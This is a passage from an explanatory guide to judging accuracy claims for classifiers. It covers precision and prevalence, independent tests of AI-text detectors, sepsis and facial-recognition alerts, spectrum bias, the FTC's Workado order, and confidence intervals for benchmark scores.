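*An empirical evaluation of imbalanced data strategies* (2018) describes it as the Pearson correlation between the tool's answers and the correct ones. It is 1 for a perfect tool, around 0 for guessing and −1 for a tool that is always wrong.

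Every tool in the next table is 97% accurate:

| Tool and prevalence | Precision | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags, 3% | no flags | 0.50 | 0 | undefined, usually set to 0 |
| Finds half, 3% | 50% | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Essay detector, 50% | 97% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Essay detector, 5% | 63% | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Essay detector, 1% | 25% | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

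All three measures reveal when a tool never flags anything, but each has a weakness. Balanced accuracy is still 0.97 for the essay detector even when three out of four flags are wrong. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) gives a similar example, with a balanced accuracy of 0.83 and a precision of 0.25.

F1 doesn't include the true negatives, so it depends on which class the testers call positive. The tool that finds half the positives has an F1 of 0.50, which would become 0.98 if the testers swapped the names of the two classes. On a balanced test, the baseline for F1 is 0.67, which a tool gets by flagging everything.

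The Matthews correlation doesn't change when the testers swap the classes, but very different tools can have the same value. It is 0.48 for the tool that finds half the positives and is right in half of its flags. It is also 0.48 for the essay detector at a prevalence of 1%, which finds nearly all the AI essays but is wrong in three flags out of four. F1 and the Matthews correlation also change with prevalence, so a figure from a balanced test doesn't apply to a school where AI essays are rare.

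*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) argues for expected cost instead, which weights each kind of error by its cost, as in choosing a threshold. If a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, the tool that finds half the positives costs 1,650 over the 10,000 cases, and never flagging anything costs 3,000. If those costs are reversed, the tool still costs 1,650, but never flagging anything costs only 300. A buyer therefore can't choose between the two using a formula that leaves out the cost of each error.

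Plain accuracy is a good measure when the classes are balanced and both kinds of error are equally bad. For example, a program might sort letters between two departments that receive equal numbers, with any misdirected letter arriving a day late. Its accuracy equals its balanced accuracy, the baseline is 50%, and a manager can easily see that 97% means three late letters in every hundred. A correlation coefficient would be harder to interpret. When both errors are equally bad, accuracy ranks tools correctly even if one class is rare. The tie between the two screening tools seems absurd because most people assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

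### Independent tests of AI-text detectors

The useful figures for a real detector are its false positive rate and miss rate, preferably measured by someone other than the seller. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports tests of three commercial detectors and one open-source model, RoBERTa, which its developers had trained on output from the early language model GPT-2. The researchers collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. They then had each of four AI models write a matching set.

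At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 0.11%, GPTZero 0.71% and RoBERTa 95%. Miss rates varied with the model that had written the text, from 1.3% to 2.7% for Pangram, from 0.3% to 2.9% for GPTZero and from 2.7% to 37% for Originality.ai.

Epoch AI tested the same three commercial products in the versions available in June 2026. Its 495 human passages came from 99 established writers of blogs, fiction and science. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%, and 16 of those were fiction. When newer AI models wrote from a short, plain prompt, the detectors missed at most 2 of 297 passages. When the models imitated an author's style after receiving five of that author's passages, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing, all three missed about a quarter or more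 of the imitations.

Bayes' rule turns these rates into precision. The miss rates from Jabarian and Imas are averages over the four AI models, and those from Epoch AI are for plain prompts.

| Detector and test | False positive rate | Miss rate | Precision at 5% prevalence | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai, Jabarian and Imas | 0.11% | 19% | 97% | 88% |
| GPTZero, Jabarian and Imas | 0.71% | 1.4% | 88% | 58% |
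| Originality.ai, Epoch AI | 3.8% | 0.3% | 58% | 21% |
| RoBERTa, Jabarian and Imas | 95% | 1.1% | 5% | 1% |

Based on the test by Jabarian and Imas, GPTZero would be 99% accurate on equal numbers of human and AI passages, but if only 1% of the passages were AI-written, more than 40% of its flags would be wrong. The two rows for Originality.ai come from different versions and different texts. At the same 1% prevalence, its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 88% in one row and 21% in the other, because the false positive rate is higher in the second.

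The formula gives Pangram a precision of 100% because it flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, but that figure is too good to take literally. If Pangram wrongly flagged one human passage in 1,000, it would still have about a 14% chance of flagging none of 1,992. With that error rate, about 91% of its flags would be right at a prevalence of 1%.

Sometimes the thing sought is common. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran detectors on 7,462 applications to an American master's program, each with five essays. In the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT, GPTZero, using its strictest label, falsely flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of essays and at least one essay from 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants. In 2025, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the program prohibited AI. If the false positive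 rate per applicant was still no higher than 1.4%, at least 97% of the flagged applicants had submitted an AI-written essay.

That calculation uses only the label for mainly AI-written text. Detectors also have a "mixed" label for documents written partly by a person and partly by AI. When Isley and colleagues also counted that label, Pangram's false positive rate rose to between 6% and 12% of applicants. A school should find out which labels a seller's error rate covers.

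Detectors can also flag text that a person wrote and AI then edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts of published papers. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model rewrote all 642 abstracts to improve the prose, GPTZero flagged 38% of the older ones and 49% of the newer ones, and Pangram flagged 64% and 80%. These flags would be false accusations at a university that permits AI help with wording, but correct at one that forbids all AI rewriting. The rewriting prompt went beyond grammar correction, so these rates may overstate the risk to a student who uses AI only to correct grammar.

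In the same study, at most 4% of the AI-written versions were flagged after being run through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to evade detection. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram largely robust to a different humanizer, so neither result is a safe guide to how well a detector will handle another one.

Other detectors and other kinds of text can give far worse results. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports false positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector, on academic writing produced by non-native speakers before ChatGPT. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one widely downloaded detector flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages and tended to score them as more AI-like than machine-written ones. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) warns that performance drops sharply on short answers, so an error rate measured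 on 500-word passages doesn't apply to a two-sentence reply.

For a school, small error rates also add up over many essays. At a false positive rate of 0.2% per essay, about 8% of students who each write 40 honest essays would receive at least one false flag, if errors fell at random. At 3%, about 70% would. Errors probably cluster on students who write in a particular style, so fewer students would be falsely accused, but some of them would be accused repeatedly.

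A school can improve precision by running the detector only on essays that a teacher has reason to doubt. If 30% of those essays are AI-written, the detector's precision is 93%, compared with 63% when 5% are. Even then, 7% of the flagged students are innocent, so a school needs other evidence before it punishes anyone. Karr and colleagues suggest drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation of the work.

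A scientific publisher may worry more about the AI-written papers a detector misses. If 200 of 1,000 submissions are AI imitations, a detector that never flags a human author but misses a quarter of the imitations will still clear 50 of them, about 6% of the 850 papers it clears.

### Alerts in hospitals and on the street

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is rare enough among hospital patients to cause the same difficulty. Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff which patients may develop it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research that found the first version had a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%.

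*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates the second version. With each hospital stay counted once, the model's AUC was 0.86, which the researchers call excellent, but only 14.5% of the patients flagged at a threshold of 25 developed sepsis. The model scores each patient repeatedly, and when the researchers counted each prediction separately, precision fell to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A larger study of 227,091 hospital stays, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also found a high AUC, between 0.82 and 0.92, but low precision and many alerts. One correct warning in seven may be acceptable if a nurse can check the patient quickly, but staff who get 24 false alerts for each true one may stop responding.

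Precision can be high even when the target is very rare, as in police facial recognition, where cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5%. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces, so there was about one correct alert for every 1,500 faces. Precision was high because the false positive rate was only 0.0003%.

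The same false positive rate can occur with a precision of zero. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces in a pilot at the stations and got one alert, which was false. That is also a false positive rate of about 0.0003%. Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, and a single alert is weak evidence about precision. We can't tell from the published counts whether few people on the watchlist walked past or the cameras missed them.

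The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists alerts and estimated faces for each deployment. In Croydon on 9 January, one of nine alerts was false. The record gives a false alert rate of 0.01% because it divides the one false alert by the estimated 7,720 faces seen. Dividing by the nine alerts instead gives 11%.

The record doesn't count the wanted people whom the cameras missed, so nobody can calculate sensitivity from it. Those misses would barely affect accuracy. If the cameras in 2024–25 had missed as many wanted people as they found, they would still have been right on about 99.9% of faces.

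## Easy cases, hard cases and different groups

Bayes' rule lets a school replace the test's share of AI-written essays with its own. But the calculation still uses the sensitivity and specificity from the company's test, which depend on the essays the company chose. A detector that catches 97% of essays pasted straight from a chatbot will probably catch fewer of those that a student has reworked. The school can correct for this only if somebody has measured the tool on each kind of essay separately.

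### How the mix of cases sets the figure

Suppose a tool is right on 99% of easy cases and 79% of hard ones. Its accuracy then depends on the case mix, the proportions of easy, hard and different kinds of cases in the set:

| Case mix | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 79% | 97% |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 79% | 89% |
| 10% easy, 90% hard | 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 79% | 81% |

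The tool is the same in every row. In the first mix, hard cases make up 10% of the total but produce 70% of the errors. A customer who sends the tool only the cases that staff couldn't settle themselves may therefore see accuracy closer to 79% than to 97%.

Case mix can also reverse a comparison between products. Suppose a rival is right on 99.5% of easy cases and 85% of hard ones, which makes it better than the first product on both. If its maker tests it on an even mix, it scores about 92%, and a buyer who compares the two advertised figures will choose the worse product.

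A seller can end up with an easy test without meaning to, because easy cases usually take the least work to collect. A chatbot can produce 500 essays in an afternoon, but finding 500 that students have disguised takes far longer. In Epoch AI's test, the detectors missed almost no passages written from a plain prompt, but they missed at least a tenth of those that imitated a particular author. Conversely, a benchmark built from cases that earlier models got wrong will make a product look worse than it would be on everyday work.

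Testers should decide what counts as hard before they run the product, using something they can record for each case, such as the length of a text, the quality of an image or whether the labellers disagreed. If they sort the cases afterwards by what the product got wrong, the "easy" group will score well by definition. NIST's statistical models can also estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of many AI models.

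### Spectrum bias

Doctors had this problem long before AI products existed. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why so many medical tests had looked excellent at first and then disappointed. One reason was that researchers had tried the tests only on people who were clearly ill or clearly healthy. The resulting error is now called spectrum bias, because such studies cover only the two ends of the spectrum of patients.

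One example is a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours release. In 1969 Thomson, Krupey and colleagues found raised levels in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, a sensitivity of 97%. Later studies included patients with early tumours, who often had normal levels, and patients with other diseases of the bowel or liver, who often had raised ones. Doctors still use the test to follow patients after treatment, but not to screen for cancer.

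A hypothetical test shows how much difference this can make. It flags 97% of patients with advanced disease but only 50% of those with early disease. It wrongly flags 3% of healthy volunteers but 20% of people with similar symptoms from another cause. In the clinic, everyone has symptoms, a fifth of patients have the disease, and 70% of those cases are at an early stage.

| | Study: advanced disease and healthy volunteers | Clinic |
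|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97% | 0.3 × 97% + 0.7 × 50% = 64% |
| Specificity | 97% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 80% = 77% |

A careful doctor might combine the study's sensitivity and specificity with the clinic's prevalence of 20% and calculate that 89% of flagged patients have the disease, but the true share is 44%. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same from the study to the clinic only if the sick patients are equally sick in both places and the others are equally easy to tell from them, although people often describe both figures as fixed properties of a test that don't change with prevalence.

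Some studies include only patients who have the disease. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, a review of AI in mouth and jaw disease, includes a study that tested chatbots on photographs of oral lichen planus, a chronic inflammation of the mouth's lining. All 128 patients had it. ChatGPT-4o recognized 59% of the cases at first and 77% after the researchers described the disease's typical features, while Claude Opus went from 15% to 50%. According to the review, such a test can't measure specificity. A program that answered "lichen planus" to every photograph would score 100%, so the descriptions may have taught the models to recognize the disease or may only have made them more likely to give that answer for any photograph.

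### The Workado case

In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, finalized an order against Workado, whose accuracy figure came from the wrong kind of text. Workado, formerly called Content at Scale, sold a detector for AI-written text, mainly to marketers. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, its website advertised "98% accuracy", and in places 98.3%, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. Workado also claimed there that the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

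Two students at a Norwegian university built the model Workado used. They made it for an undergraduate thesis on machine-generated academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, with no text from blogs, Wikipedia or other chatbots. The FTC alleged that Workado never tested the detector on the marketing text its customers submitted, and relied instead on the students' published results for academic text.

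Those results were probably sound as far as they went. The students' page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, gives this model an accuracy of 98.2% on abstracts. They had also tested it on other writing, and the FTC took its lower figures from those tests:

| Text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts, human and AI | Accuracy | 98.2% |
| Research abstracts, AI-written only | Sensitivity | 99.7% |
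| Non-academic text, human and AI | Accuracy, best result | 74.5% |
| Non-academic text, AI-written only | Sensitivity | 53.2% |

The last figure became the best known, and official summaries describe it differently. In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model correctly identified as AI-written. This is a sensitivity, which leaves out human writing. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) keeps this meaning but calls the figure an accuracy on "non-academic AI-generated text". The FTC's press release of April 2025 gives 53% as the accuracy on "general-purpose content", which a reader would take to include human writing. On a mix of AI and human writing, the best accuracy was 74.5%.

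The same release quotes an FTC official who compared the product to a coin toss. That comparison is fair for a marketer who only wants to know whether a detector will catch an AI-written advertisement, but a coin would also flag half of all human writing. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the specificity was 2 × 74.5 − 53.2, or 95.8%, close to the 96.7% or so implied by the students' figures for abstracts. On that assumption, moving to unfamiliar text hardly changed how often the model wrongly flagged human writing, and nearly all of the lost accuracy came from AI text it missed.

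The students trained another model on both Wikipedia introductions and abstracts, and its overall score hid the same weakness. Its F1 was 0.993 on a mixed test, 0.997 on Wikipedia text alone and 0.829 on abstracts alone. The overall score is so close to the Wikipedia score that it suggests the mixed test contained few abstracts.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it may not make any claim about how well its products detect AI content unless the claim isn't misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for it. It must keep the records behind that evidence:

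- the test protocol, the test data and where the data came from
- the proportions of the different classes of case
- the steps taken to keep training and test data apart
- the reasons for thinking that the test data suit the product's expected uses
- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices.

It must also email its subscribers about the settlement and send the FTC a compliance report after one year and then each year for the next three years. The order normally lasts 20 years and includes no fine, but each later violation could cost it up to $53,088.

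Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The FTC declined, saying that the duty to hold sufficient evidence already covered the problem. The published analysis had also described a duty to post a summary of the evidence on the company's website. The final order refers to that provision by name but doesn't contain it, so a customer still can't see the evidence without asking for it.

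### Testing at a new site

To find out whether a figure holds elsewhere, a seller can have someone test the product at a place that supplied no development data. Doctors call this external validation. It changes many things at once, including the patients, equipment, staff and how people record diagnoses. Accuracy usually drops somewhat, as it did when researchers gave newer documents to image models trained on RVL-CDIP.

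The best-known example is the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays and still missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

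Wong and colleagues defined sepsis by clinical criteria, whereas Epic had relied partly on billing codes, so differences in the reference labels may also explain some of the gap. Measured accuracy also depends on when the model scores the patient. A patient who already has a fever, has had a blood test ordered and is on antibiotics is an easy case, but an alert at that point comes too late to help much. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

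Epic has since replaced the model. The second version has AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.63 for the first, but a hospital should check how early in the illness each version made its predictions before comparing these figures. Epic recommends adjusting the second version to each hospital's own data. A hospital that does so has a slightly different product from other hospitals and needs its own test.

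### Comparing a product with people

Sellers often compare their product's accuracy with that of people. Whether the comparison is fair depends on which people took the test, which cases it included and what help they had. Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, is a good example because the researchers varied some of these conditions.

MAI-DxO uses several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. It starts with little information, decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests and revises its ideas as the results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The main test has 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains that a separate language model,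 the "Gatekeeper", holds each case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or the AI asks for it.

| Version and cases | Help allowed to physicians | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, very hard published cases | None | 85% | 20% |
| 2026, very hard published cases | None | 83% | 22% |
| 2026, very hard published cases | Textbooks and internet search | 83% | 36% |
| 2026, more typical emergency cases | – | 80% | 47% |

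The 2025 figures are from The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The 21 physicians in that version were all generalists and could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. Commentators objected that no doctor works like that. The 2026 figures, which 박 (2026) reported in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* on the Korean news site iNews24, partly support this objection. Physicians with reference materials scored 14 points higher than those without, and the AI's advantage shrank from nearly four times to a little over twice, though it was still 47 points ahead.

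Even the physicians with books were not the people who would normally handle such cases. A hospital would call in one or more specialists, and the physicians in the study were not specialists working together (Fox News, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test*, 2026). The study supports the conclusion that MAI-DxO does much better on these cases than a generalist working alone. It doesn't show whether the system beats a hospital's specialists, or whether a doctor using the system would do better than the system or the specialists alone.

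The choice of cases matters just as much. The journal publishes these cases because they are rare, confusing and instructive, and each ends in a confirmed diagnosis of a serious condition. Like the photographs of lichen planus, they can't show how often the AI would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in somebody with a cold. On the emergency cases, the physicians scored 11 points higher than on the hard ones and the AI scored 3 points lower, so the gap narrowed to 33 points.

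The AI's lead would probably narrow further in an ordinary clinic. Suppose 5% of patients there are as difficult as the published cases, and doctors are right about 36% of them, as in the study, and 95% of the rest. The doctors' overall accuracy would be 92.1%. If the AI were also right about 95% of the ordinary patients, its accuracy would be 94.4%, a lead of about two points. If it were right about only 92% of them, it would score 91.6% and fall slightly behind. Nobody can tell from a test on hard cases which of these assumptions is closer to the truth. The AI could still make a very large difference for the difficult 5%.

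The Gatekeeper's simulated patients also don't forget symptoms, misunderstand questions or get worse while waiting for a result, as real patients do. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should be a better guide.

### What an average hides about groups of people

Easy and hard cases sometimes fall along the lines of sex, age or ethnic group. In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the face search tool in the Police National Database. Officers use this tool to compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with millions of custody photographs. The laboratory measured the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches that return a possible match when the person isn't in the database at all. At one of the lower threshold settings, it found these rates:

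| Group | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At these rates, if the tool ran 10,000 searches for people who aren't in the database (8,500 white, 1,000 Asian and 500 Black), about 71 searches would return a false match. The tool would be right 99.3% of the time, and a seller could honestly advertise that figure. White people would make up 85% of the searches but about 5% of the false matches. The rate for Black people is itself an average, which hides how much higher the rate is for Black women, at about 25 times the rate for Black men.

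These differences arise partly because the tool applies one threshold to everyone. It gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and photographs of two strangers tend to score higher in some groups than in others, often because the developers had fewer faces from those groups to train on. A threshold that rules out nearly all pairs of strangers in one group therefore wrongly accepts many as matches in another. NIST found in its 2019 study of demographic effects that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Some algorithms developed in China did not have elevated false positive rates for East Asian faces, which fits the training data explanation.

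*The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had ordered a higher threshold in 2024 to reduce the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. Some of the lost matches would have been false, so the drop overstates how many real leads the forces lost.

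The laboratory had found a similar pattern in 2023, when it tested the police's live face recognition cameras. At a threshold of 0.6 or above, it found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, Black people received more of the false alerts. False alerts were so rare at 0.6, about one for every 6,000 people checked against a watchlist of 10,000 faces, that the test could have missed a moderate difference. A claim that a product treats groups equally therefore needs to state the threshold and rest on a test with enough errors to compare. The FTC has acted against one seller of face recognition software, IntelliVision, over claims that its software was free of racial and gender bias.

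### Reporting results by subgroup

Accuracy figures for small groups are unreliable, so publishing a separate figure for every group is an imperfect remedy. Suppose a tool is right on 97% of cases in every group, and its maker divides 1,000 test cases into 20 groups of 50. There is a 73% chance that at least one group will score 92% or lower by luck, and about four groups will score 100%. A critic or a salesperson could cite whichever scores suited them, but the differences between groups would be due to chance.

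It's better to choose a few groups before the test, with a clear reason for each. A face search tool needs results by sex, by ethnic group and by combinations of the two, since Black women fared so much worse than Black men. An essay detector needs separate results for students writing in a second language. A tool that reads scans needs separate results for each type of scanner and each stage of the disease. Testers can still look through other groups afterwards, but should treat a bad result there as a reason to collect new cases and test again.

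Testers need more cases from a small group than a random sample would supply. If a group makes up 4% of patients, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 40 of them. The testers can collect 400 instead, report that group's result, and give it a weight of 4% in the overall figure. If the tool is right on 90% of that group and 97.3% of everyone else, the overall accuracy is 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 97.3%, or 97.0%. Without the weighting, the extra cases would make the overall figure too low.

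Sensitivity and specificity are more useful than accuracy for each group, because accuracy also depends on prevalence, which can differ between groups. A tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% is 98.6% accurate in a group where 2% of people have the disease and 93.3% accurate where 30% do, although it works equally well in both. But each measure uses only some of the cases. In a group of 400 with a prevalence of 2%, the sensitivity is based on about eight people, so the testers may have to look for more patients with the disease.

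When more cases are out of reach, statisticians often pull a small group's result towards the overall one. A simple version is

estimate = *w* × group result + (1 − *w*) × overall result, where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of cases in the group, and *k* is a number that statisticians set according to how much the groups really seem to differ. With *k* = 200 and an overall accuracy of 97%, a group of 50 cases that scored 92% gets an estimate of 96%. A group of 1,000 with the same score gets 92.8%, because a score based on that many cases is unlikely to be off by five points by chance. This reduces false alarms about small groups, but it also makes a product that really does fail a small group look better than it is. The maker should publish the raw counts beside the estimates, such as 46 correct out of 50.

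## How far chance could have moved the figure

A tool that is right on 97% of all the essays it could ever receive won't get exactly 970 right in every sample of 1,000. The score varies a little because some samples happen to include more hard essays than others. Statisticians call this variation sampling error, and it occurs even when a test is run properly. It is the easiest thing to check about an accuracy figure, because an outsider usually needs only the number of cases and the number the product got right.

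### The interval around a score

A confidence interval is the range of true accuracies compatible with a result. If testers repeated a test many times with fresh cases and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true accuracy.

The simplest method uses the standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true value. For a score *p* (as a fraction) on *n* cases, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it beside every score, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% interval. For 97 right out of 100, the interval is 93.7% to 100.3%, which has an impossible upper limit. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this approximation on tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

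The Wilson interval works better for small tests and for scores close to 100%. With *z* = 1.96 for the 95% level, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a score of 97 out of 100, the interval is centered on 95.3% and extends 3.7 points each way. The center is lower than the score because the true accuracy has more room to fall below 97% than above it.

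| Result | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 97 of 100 | 97% | 91.5% to 99.0% |
| 970 of 1,000 | 97% | 95.7% to 97.9% |
| 9,700 of 10,000 | 97% | 96.6% to 97.3% |

If a 97% accuracy figure comes from 100 cases, a buyer can't rule out that the product is wrong one time in twelve. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many cases.

If a product makes no errors on a test of *n* items, its true error rate is probably no higher than 3/*n*. This limit, called the rule of three, approximates the error rate *e* that would still leave a 5% chance of an error-free result, found by solving (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05. A product that gets 100 out of 100 right could therefore be only 97% accurate. Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages in the test by Jabarian and Imas, so the limit for its rate of false flags is about 0.15%, or three wrongly flagged passages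 in 2,000.

Sensitivity and specificity each need their own interval. If 30 of 1,000 scans show a tumour and the product finds 27, its sensitivity is 90%, with an interval from 74% to 97%. Adding healthy scans to the test does not narrow this interval.

### Telling two products apart

One detector advertises 97% and another 96%. To find out whether the first is really better, a buyer could test each on its own set of essays. Testers usually plan for a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting one that does. The number of cases for each product is then about

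(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.04) / 0.01² ≈ 5,300

Detecting a one-point difference therefore takes 10,600 labelled essays in total. Telling 97% from 90% takes only about 190 per product. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates the number needed for any gap. It cites 2020 research that found standard-sized language test sets too small to detect many of the differences that papers report as significant.

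A paired test, which runs both products on the same essays, needs far fewer of them. Suppose the two detectors share most of their mistakes. Both are wrong on 2% of essays, only the better one is right on another 2%, and only the worse one is right on 1%. Their accuracies are still 97% and 96%, but about 2,350 essays are now enough. The products disagree on about 70 of those essays, and the better one is right on roughly 47 of the 70. If the products were equally good, each would be expected to be right on about half. On the other 2,280 essays, both products are right or both are wrong, so those essays no longer add noise to the comparison. If the products' errors were unrelated, the paired test would need about 5,300 essays, which is still half the total for separate tests.

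A paired comparison requires the result for each case, and two percentages on two websites don't supply that. Miller shows how much the intervals matter with two fictional language models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 5,000 | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
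| MGSM (school mathematics in many languages) | 2,500 | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought wins two of the three, and by larger margins. But the only lead that chance can't easily explain is Galleon's, on MATH.

### Cases that come in groups

MGSM has half as many questions as MATH, but its interval is more than twice as wide. MGSM consists of 250 problems, each asked in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in English will often fail it in French too. The 2,500 answers therefore provide less information than answers to 2,500 separate problems would.

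Medical images have the same problem. A test of 1,000 images might come from only 50 patients, with 20 images each. The amount of information lost depends on the within-patient correlation, which is 0 if the product's errors on one patient's images are unrelated and 1 if it always gets all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong. With *m* images per patient and a correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent images is

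*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

At a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 images are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 149, independent images. The interval around a score of 97% then runs from roughly 93% to 99%, instead of 95.7% to 97.9%. Adding more images of the same 50 patients hardly helps. With 100 images each, or 5,000 in all, the test would be equivalent to 163 independent images, and at this correlation the limit for 50 patients is 167.

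Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for grouping, using results from Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the corrected standard error was about three times as large, so the test gives about as much information as 1,000 unrelated questions. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM but only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the ratio varies this much, testers have to measure how strongly results within a group are correlated. One common method is to resample whole groups, such as patients or passages, at random many times and see how much the score changes.

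The five models in five-fold cross-validation share most of their training cases, so an interval that treats their scores as independent will usually be too narrow. Published error margins often seem to be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found the standard errors from typical language model evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small. If so, a published margin of ±1 point should be between ±1.7 and ±2.5 points.

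### The questions in the test and others like them

All of these intervals treat the test cases as a sample from a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) explains why this is a choice. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions. This distinction matters most for the interval.

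If a product always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 97 of 100 right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 97%, because running the test again would give the same score. Its generalized accuracy could be anywhere from 91.5% to 99%, since another 100 questions might have been easier or harder for it. If the product's answers vary from run to run, benchmark accuracy has an interval too, but a narrower one, because the choice of questions doesn't contribute to it.

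Evaluators usually divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*, whether they want benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. *New Report*, NIST's overview of the publication, says the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can also differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. Almost all buyers need generalized accuracy, except a company whose product will only ever be used on a fixed list of 100 forms, which needs benchmark accuracy.

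NIST also demonstrates a method that other sciences use routinely, the generalized linear mixed model. It estimates how able each AI model is and how difficult each question is, both at the same time, from all the answers together. The model is "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed quantities and the difficulties as random draws from a population of questions. In a simple version, if *P* is the probability of a right answer,

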